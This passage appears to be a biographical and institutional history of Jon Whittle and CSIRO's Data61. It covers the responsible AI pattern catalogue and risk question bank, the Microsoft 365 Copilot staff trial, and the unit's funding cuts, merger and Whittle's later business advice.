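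By February 2023 the catalogue had 63 patterns. The 24 governance patterns are for regulators, managers and project leaders, and include certification, ethics committees and diverse teams. The 17 process patterns are methods for developers to use at particular stages, from deciding whether a problem needs AI to releasing a system gradually. The 22 product patterns are parts of the software, such as an "ethical black box" that records what a system did so that investigators can reconstruct an accident.

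Patterns from different groups can support each other. For example, one governance pattern is for an organisation to list the components in its AI software, with their versions and suppliers, so that a buyer can trace a faulty component. A matching product pattern provides the registry that stores the list.

CSIRO's *AI Mode Switcher* describes a product pattern that lets users turn the AI part of a system on or off. In the catalogue's examples, Tesla drivers can override driver assistance, and a staff member on Baidu's self-driving minibus can take over by braking. In the earlier interviews, a drone specialist had asked what happens if the remote pilot flicks the switch and the drone doesn't react, perhaps because the radio link has failed. The 2021 version of the pattern partly covers this problem by listing the quality of the non-AI components as a limitation.

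The catalogue's breadth is useful to an organisation starting from nothing, but it stretches the idea of a pattern. It includes a switch and a registry, which an engineer can install, but also "responsible AI regulation" and "leadership commitment", which are closer to policies than to reusable solutions.

### One pattern in a financial services chatbot

*Developing Responsible Chatbots for Financial Services* (Lu, Luo and colleagues, 2023), which has co-authors from the bank Westpac and the software company Atlassian, applies the catalogue to the development of a chatbot. One of the patterns it uses is the "verifiable ethical requirement", which is for teams that have to follow ethical principles when they build a particular system. Because the principles are abstract and don't cover banking or chatbots, the team writes each ethical requirement so that a person or a machine can later check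 whether the system meets it.

The team starts by collecting short statements of what users want. In the example, an Indigenous customer wants the chatbot to answer in both English and an Indigenous language. The team turns this into a requirement that every response come with several language options, including an Indigenous one. Testers check the finished chatbot against the requirement, and anyone who asks why the feature exists can trace it to the customer's statement. Whittle had used a very similar method for Clasp, where "it won't embarrass me" became a rule about who could see a user's posts.

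The pattern also has drawbacks. According to the catalogue, some principles, such as human-centred values, are hard to measure, and requirements may conflict. Its guidance is to revise or remove any ethical requirement that a team cannot check. This is sensible engineering, but it could exclude the values that interviewees mentioned least. The chatbot requirement shows another weakness. It doesn't specify which of Australia's many Indigenous languages the chatbot must use, so a chatbot could pass the test with a language the customer doesn't speak, or with a poor translation.

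Lu and colleagues went through the other stages in the same way. During conversation design, a diverse group of experts should write the answers to reduce bias. Developers should approve any changes that the chatbot's learning algorithms suggest. The organisation should release the chatbot to only some users at first, and afterwards keep records of conversations for reviewers to examine. The exercise also produced two new patterns for evaluating the chatbot: blind testing and k-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly tests a model on data held back from its training.

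Although the paper opens with ChatGPT, the study used an older kind of chatbot that ran on IBM's Watson Assistant. Staff decide which questions such a chatbot should recognise and write the answers in advance, which avoids many of the problems of a system that composes its own answers. The study therefore gives little idea of how well the patterns would work for ChatGPT.

### Questions about risk, and patterns for agents

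An organisation has to find its risks before it can choose patterns to reduce them. In *QB4AIRA*, Lee, Perera and colleagues (2023) built a bank of questions to help find those risks. They collected 382 questions from five sets of guidance, by the European Union, Canada, the state of New South Wales, Microsoft and the American standards agency NIST, then refined them to 293 and sorted them under Australia's eight principles.

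Few organisations would answer 293 questions for every project, so the question bank has three levels. Under transparency and explainability, for example, executives say at the first level whether all users can understand the system's outcome. At the second, managers might say whether the team designed the system "with interpretability in mind from the start". At the third, developers say whether they looked for the simplest and most interpretable model that would do the job. An assessor chooses the relevant principles, starts with the top question in each category, and then either goes into more detail or moves on to the next category.

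The question bank has 71 questions on human wellbeing but only four on contestability, which came from two of the five sources. Lee and colleagues suggest that themes with more questions have more potential risks. The counts may equally reflect which topics the sources covered, in which case the bank repeats their omissions.

The team later extended its patterns to AI agents. *Agent Design Pattern Catalogue* (Liu, Lo and colleagues, 2024) covers AI that takes a broad goal and works out the smaller goals for itself, but not software that acts for a person under fixed rules. Such AI agents may rely on false information generated by the underlying model. It can also be hard to explain their reasoning or decide who is accountable for what they do. The first version had 16 patterns. By November 2024, the catalogue had 18, with an analysis of the trade-offs of each and a decision model for choosing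 between them.

### Evidence and criticism

There is reasonable evidence that people can use these tools, but very little that the tools prevent harm. The chatbot paper matches patterns to risks, but it doesn't compare the result with a chatbot developed without the patterns. Lee and colleagues evaluated the question bank in two case studies, one covering eight AI projects at a national research organisation. Such an assessment can reveal risks a team has overlooked, but showing that the tool reduces harm would require following similar projects with and without it. In the September 2023 version of the catalogue, Lu and colleagues still listed testing its usefulness and effectiveness in industry as future work. The catalogue's "known uses" show that companies have adopted similar ideas, but not that those ideas worked.

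Before the catalogue existed, *Progressing Towards Responsible AI* (2020) argued that ticking boxes for fairness is far from enough without close collaboration, diverse perspectives and procedures such as audits. The Data61 team largely agreed. *Responsible AI Question Bank* (2024), a fuller version of the bank, acknowledges that yes/no questions can encourage a "checkbox mentality" and asks users to support their answers with evidence and measures of quality. In an opinion article, Zhu wrote that responsible AI was not "a box-ticking exercise" and required continuing work with many stakeholders. This is a good answer in principle, but an organisation can still use the bank just to tick boxes.

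Another criticism is that AI lacks the professional norms, legal accountability and proven methods that help make ethics effective in a field such as medicine. Zhu and colleagues accepted this in 2021. The catalogue offers methods, but they are not yet proven. It also recommends regulation and certification, which only governments and professional bodies can provide.

The wider gap remained in 2025. *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (2025), from Gothenburg in Sweden, drew on interviews with seven practitioners and a survey of 51, and found that ethical decision-making was still largely missing from how teams develop AI. *Agentic Design Patterns* (2026) argues that most existing approaches to designing agents lack a coherent theoretical foundation. Neither criticism is specific to the Data61 tools.

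### Who did the research

Qinghua Lu, Liming Zhu and Xiwei Xu wrote most of these papers together, usually with Lu as first author. Zhu, a research director at Data61, led the 2021 chapter. Conrad Sanderson was first author of two of the interview papers, and Yue Liu was first author of the agent catalogue. Didar Zowghi and Aurelie Jacquet co-authored the main pattern catalogue. Sung Une Lee was first author of the first question bank. Its second author, Harsha Perera, had led the Monash study of software engineering publications, so both people and ideas from the values research carried over into this work.

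Lu, Zhu, Whittle and Xu also wrote a book based on this research, *Responsible AI: Best Practices for Creating Trustworthy AI Systems*, published by Addison-Wesley. It includes a chapter on the catalogue.

Whittle is the last author of the 2021 chapter, the chatbot paper, the first question bank and the agent catalogue. In many sciences the last author is a senior researcher who guided the work, but it can also be the head of the organisation or the person who contributed least. Whittle was running Data61 at the time, so he probably did less of the daily research than Lu, Zhu or Xu. The research resembles his earlier work, which suggests that he influenced its direction, but we can't tell how much from the author order.

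## Directing Data61 from 2020 to 2025, and work since

Whittle's main job in these years was running Data61, which employed the responsible AI researchers. Data61 came about because the Australian government announced in May 2014 that after June 2016 it would no longer fund National ICT Australia (NICTA), a research centre founded in 2002. Long takeover talks followed, according to the CSIRO Staff Association, the agency's union. In August 2015 CSIRO and NICTA confirmed that NICTA would merge with CSIRO's digital research group to form Data61. Adrian Turner, a technology entrepreneur, became its chief executive.

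### A director instead of a chief executive

Turner stepped down in August 2019. On 4 May 2020, after an international search, CSIRO (2020) named Whittle the next head of Data61, with Simon Barry as deputy. On paper, the job was smaller than Turner's. Unlike Turner, Whittle was not on CSIRO's executive team, and his title was director, in line with CSIRO's other units.

In *Data61's Whittle marks a change in focus*, an article for the news site InnovationAus, Riley saw a "sharp turn" that softened the drive for commercial research. Turner had arrived after 19 years in Silicon Valley, while Riley considered Whittle a more traditional research manager. Riley also took the position's lower rank as a sign that CSIRO now cared less about data science as a commercial field.

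That reading is partly right. The new title may only have tidied up CSIRO's structure, and Whittle's answers to Riley were largely about industry. He mentioned a British programme that had worked with hundreds of small companies. He also said many chief executives didn't understand what AI was or how it could help their business, and he wanted Data61 to educate them. But educating companies is different from selling them research, and the goals Whittle gave in an interview with Donnellan (2020) for CSIRO's website were not commercial. He wanted to listen to staff, agree on a clear vision with them, help them build good careers, make Data61 visible abroad and "make a difference".

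Whittle also told Donnellan that he wanted closer ties with universities and the rest of CSIRO, and he counted the government's AI ethics framework among Data61's successes. Asked about working across disciplines, he repeated the lesson of the Catalyst project at Lancaster that collaborators should set out their values at the start, "so there are no nasty surprises later on".

A new strategy and job cuts followed within a year. CSIRO Staff Association's *CSIRO Chief Executive justifies Data 61 job cuts* (2021) covers a Senate hearing at which CSIRO's chief executive, Larry Marshall, defended a plan to cut up to 70 jobs at Data61. Marshall said the new strategy, which concentrated heavily on AI, would eventually create 100 new positions, though the job losses were immediate.

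### The National AI Centre

In June 2021 the government published an AI Action Plan worth A$124.1 million. Part of the money paid for the National AI Centre, which the government launched inside Data61 that December. According to the minister's announcement (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Launch of National Artificial Intelligence Centre to back Australia's AI future*), the centre was meant to coordinate the country's AI expertise and help businesses, especially small and medium ones, find the people and tools they needed. Stela Solar, who had worked on AI sales and strategy at Microsoft, became its director early in 2022.

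Whittle spoke for Data61 at the launch of the National Artificial Intelligence Centre. He called the centre a chance to direct Australia's AI research at its greatest challenges and to lead the world in "ethical AI" (Electronics Online, *Aus Govt launches National Artificial Intelligence Centre*, 2021). The minister's announcement emphasised adoption and economic growth more, but also promised "trusted, secure and responsible" AI.

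Some biographies give Whittle too much credit for the centre. Melbourne Business School's *Jon Whittle* and *Prof. Jon Whittle*, a page from the speakers' agency Saxton, both say that he founded it. The government decided to create the centre and paid for it, and Solar was its first director. When Whittle left CSIRO, two of its executives wrote to staff that he had "led the creation" of the centre, according to the technology news site Information Age. That description fits, because he headed the unit in which CSIRO set up the centre.

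CSIRO kept the centre for about two and a half years. In the 2024 budget, the government set aside $21.6 million over four years for a "reshaped" centre and an advisory body, both inside the industry department (iTnews, *Government tables $40m for "safe and responsible" AI*, 2024). The centre moved there on 1 July 2024.

### From research to government guidance

The same farewell email credited Whittle with building Australia's largest responsible AI team, which had "helped to shape government guidance around AI". In March 2023 the National AI Centre launched the Responsible AI Network to give industry advice and training. Standards Australia's *New network to boost responsible AI use by Australian industry* lists Data61 among the first "knowledge partners", alongside bodies such as the Ethics Centre and the Gradient Institute. This public record supports only part of the email's claim, because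 it shows that Data61 was involved but not what it changed.

The government's own guidance provides better evidence. In September 2024 the industry department published the *Voluntary AI Safety Standard*, which gave organisations ten "guardrails" for using AI. In October 2025 the department's Guidance for AI Adoption condensed these into six practices and added advice for developers. According to CSIRO's *Collaboration with the National AI Centre (NAIC)*, Data61's Privacy Technology Group worked on that update for a year and led the writing of two sections on transparency and explainability.

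This was a definite but limited contribution to official guidance. CSIRO's account doesn't mention the pattern catalogue or the question bank, so it isn't evidence that those tools influenced the government. The guidance was also voluntary, and it has changed quickly. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources now says the 2024 standard is no longer in use and directs readers to the National AI Centre's "Essential AI Practices".

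CSIRO also invested in research outside Data61. In December 2024 the federal science minister opened the Responsible AI Research Centre in Adelaide. CSIRO, the South Australian government and the University of Adelaide jointly contributed an initial $20 million, according to Process Online's *Government invests in responsible AI hub* (2024). Whittle also hosted a podcast for the general public, *CSIRO Presents Everyday AI*, about AI's effects on healthcare, education and the creative industries.

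### Testing Microsoft's assistant on CSIRO's own staff

In 2024 CSIRO also studied how its own staff got on with Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Outlook, Teams and Word. It gave licences to 300 staff for six months from January, as part of a government trial with more than 7,400 public servants. Muneera Bano and Didar Zowghi led the research, and Whittle and Zhu were co-authors.

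For *Survey Insights on M365 Copilot Adoption* (2024), Bano, Zowghi and colleagues surveyed the participants before and after they used Copilot. Of the 244 who answered the first survey, 86% thought Copilot would save them time, 82% that it would make them more efficient and 74% that it would make them more creative. Afterwards, 37% agreed that it had saved time and another 37% somewhat agreed. On efficiency, 18% agreed and 37% somewhat agreed. On creativity, 18% agreed and 30% somewhat agreed.

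Copilot did best at routine work. Of the respondents, 64% reported a positive effect on writing emails and documents and 60% on administrative tasks, but only 32% said it helped them stay up to date. The paper's summary of the second survey reverses this, listing email writing as an area for improvement and staying up to date as a success. When asked how likely they were to recommend Copilot, respondents gave an average score of 7.13 out of 10, though seven people answered 0 or 1.

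Ethical concerns became more common over the trial, rising from 24 people (9.8%) before it to 31 (18%) afterwards, when a further 29 were unsure. Several concerns were about access. Copilot could find documents in CSIRO's systems without their authors knowing, and some staff thought it was breaking into files when it was showing people documents they already had permission to open. Staff also worried about who would keep meeting recordings, and whether managers would use Copilot to justify cutting administrative jobs. People with ethical concerns were less likely to recommend Copilot.

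The rise from 9.8% to 18% is suggestive, but some people answered only one of the surveys. The paper gives the number of replies to the second survey as 177 in some places and 171 in others, and the percentages match 171. Well over 100 licence holders didn't reply to it, and they may have had fewer concerns or stopped using Copilot.

The interviews were less favourable. In mid-2024, Bano, Zowghi and colleagues asked 27 participants 32 questions each for *A Qualitative Study of User Perception of M365 AI Copilot* (2025). Only six said Copilot had met their expectations. One participant called it "kind of useless" for almost anything except transcribing meetings. Many found that they spent the time they had saved on checking and correcting what Copilot wrote, which Bano and colleagues call a "productivity paradox". Most thought the user was responsible for any mistakes that got through, though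 some said people would inevitably make mistakes if the organisation's controls were weak.

Staff from CSIRO's IT department, which was running the trial, conducted the interviews. This kept participants anonymous to the researchers, but it meant they had to criticise Copilot to the people introducing it. Many did so anyway, which makes their complaints fairly believable. Both papers rely on volunteers' accounts of their own work and have no comparison group, so neither can show how much time Copilot saved. The findings also apply to the Copilot of early 2024, and AI tools have improved greatly since. At the time, the findings complicated CSIRO's decision about a wider rollout, as Brookes reported in *‘Kind of useless’*.

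### The funding shortfall

By then Data61 was short of money. CSIRO had received an extra $454 million in the October 2020 budget to help it through the pandemic, and that money ended in 2023–24. CSIRO also points to slow growth in its core government funding, which rose by 1.3% a year over 15 years while inflation averaged 2.7%. At those rates, the funding lost almost a fifth of its purchasing power.

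In March 2024, Data61's leaders told staff that a shortfall might reduce the unit's operations by up to 20%. The union feared that almost 100 jobs would go. Brookes reported in *CSIRO’s Data61 braces for job losses, funding crunch* that CSIRO said it had made no decision about redundancies there but wouldn't rule them out. In August 2024, CSIRO's new chief executive, Doug Hilton, announced that 375 to 500 support jobs would go across the agency. He told a Senate hearing the same year that CSIRO planned no job cuts at Data61.

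Staff still left, and the union counts 120 departures from July 2024, which it calls "shadow cuts". It lists 59 resignations, 42 fixed-term contracts that ended without renewal, seven retirements and ten casual staff whom CSIRO let go. These add up to 118, and the union doesn't explain the other two. Early-career researchers were the largest group, holding 28 of the lost posts.

"Cuts" fairly describes the lapsed contracts and the casual staff, but it is harder to apply to the resignations, which make up half the total. Some of those people may have left because they saw no future at Data61, and an employer saves just as much by leaving their jobs empty, but others may have left for ordinary reasons. The CSIRO Staff Association had also overstated the number of lapsed fixed-term research contracts. It put the number at more than 100 in *The mood is ominous at CSIRO* (October 2025), but the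 later breakdown lists 42.

CSIRO's position on the total is unclear. According to the union, the agency admitted to 120 job losses in November 2025, hours before another Senate hearing. But in April 2026 a CSIRO spokesperson would not confirm the number to InnovationAus. The *Challenges* chapter of a Senate inquiry's report also gives the figure of 120, or roughly 20% of the unit's workforce, but takes both numbers from the union. The inquiry acknowledged that CSIRO had structural funding problems and didn't recommend more money.

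### Departure and merger

Whittle left Data61 on 14 November 2025, the same day Marcus Zipper stepped down as director of CSIRO's manufacturing unit. CSIRO had announced both men's appointments in a single statement five and a half years earlier. Whittle's deputy, Aaron Quigley, had moved to the Australian National University in October. Liming Zhu, who had led much of the responsible AI research, became acting director of Data61.

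The union wrote that Whittle and Zipper "jumped ship", which implies that they expected the merger. Whittle did not respond when Information Age asked for comment, and the timing alone does not establish a motive.

CSIRO began talking to staff later that November about merging Data61 with Manufacturing, and confirmed the merger in April 2026. The combined research unit, called Technology, was due to start in May. CSIRO argued that both units had been dividing their time between their own research and support for other parts of the agency, and that a single unit would make it easier to take an idea from research into use. The union called it the end of "the Data61 experiment". Research on responsible AI continued after the Data61 name was dropped. CSIRO's *AI bias isn't just an error in the algorithm* (2026), an article published that August, appears on the agency's responsible AI pages under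 the new unit's label.

### Advising business

Whittle is now a professorial fellow at Melbourne Business School, where he works in the Institute for Digital Innovation and AI and teaches executives and MBA students. He has also founded a company, Goldilocks AI. In a 2026 episode of Melbourne Business School's *In Business with AI*, he called himself an "AI positivist", meaning that he believes AI is a force for good but has "pretty serious risks that we need to manage". He thinks the truth usually lies between the views of people who expect AI to solve everything and those who expect it to end humanity.

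CSIRO's publishing arm released his book *AI for Business: A Guide to AI Adoption* in January 2026. In a review for the book trade, also titled *AI for Business*, Lomas describes the book's four parts (Context, Why, How and Bigger Picture) and praises its attention to ethics, cybersecurity and the environmental cost of AI. Whittle acknowledges in the book that generative AI helped him produce it.

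On the podcast, he gave leaders a very similar plan, which was to learn enough about AI to see through the hype, decide how it serves their organisation's purpose, manage the change among their staff, and understand the "bigger picture" of ethics and security. Judging by this plan, about a quarter of his advice concerns responsibility. His speakers' agency offers four talks with a similar balance. Two are about making AI succeed in a company, one is about emerging technologies, and one is about effects on society such as harm to mental health and the environment.

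Much of the rest resembles Whittle's work on model-driven engineering. He and his colleagues had called code generation a red herring, and he now says that productivity is "a bit of a red herring" in AI. Individuals may finish tasks faster, he argues, but the company gains nothing unless it plans how to use the time saved, and it will miss the larger opportunity if it only speeds up what it already does. He tells companies to budget ten dollars for training and other human costs for every dollar spent on the technology, a ratio he takes from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's work on earlier digital projects. The Copilot trial fits this advice reasonably well, since Bano and colleagues blamed part of the disappointment on too little training. But people also complained that Copilot made mistakes, which better change management would not have fixed.

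Whittle argues that people can't check every decision an AI system makes. He recommends letting low-risk decisions through and sending risky ones to a person, and cites Stanford research for a rule of thumb that AI can handle about 80% of decisions alone. Sorting decisions by risk is sensible, but the 80% figure is less useful because the right share must be very different for a hospital and a marketing department. Someone also has to work out which decisions are risky, which was the purpose of Data61's question bank.

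He told the podcast that there is now too much guidance on responsible AI and that it needs condensing. Instead of sending listeners to the question bank, he offered four ways to treat a chatbot's output: surrender to it, verify it, work with it as a partner or reject it. He favours partnership. The list is much easier to remember than the question bank, but it covers only how one person uses a chatbot. It wouldn't help a bank find out whether its lending system treats customers fairly, or help those customers challenge a decision.

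In Melbourne Business School's *How executives can develop AI literacy*, Whittle says that AI agents mostly expose security weaknesses that a company already has. Employees rarely come across a confidential file left open to them by mistake, because people are bad at searching, but an agent will find it at once. CSIRO's staff had noticed much the same thing when Copilot began turning up documents that nobody expected it to find.
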